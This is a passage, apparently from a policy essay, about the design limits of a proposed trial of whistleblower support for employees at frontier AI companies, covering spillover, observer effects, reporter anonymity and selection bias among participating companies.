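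Employees talk to colleagues on other teams, so the benefits could spread to the comparison group and make the support look less effective than it is. The evaluators' presence might also make every team more careful. To protect participants, the evaluators should record what happened to each fault without learning who reported it.

The trial could not measure the effect of a law, because a legislature cannot protect only half of a company's teams. Illinois's new whistleblower rules will not provide a good natural experiment either, since so few frontier AI employees work there. A one-year trial could show whether support gets known faults fixed sooner, but not whether it prevents a catastrophe, which would be too rare to count. Companies that already treat reports well would probably be the most willing to take part, so the results might not apply to a company that wants to silence its staff.
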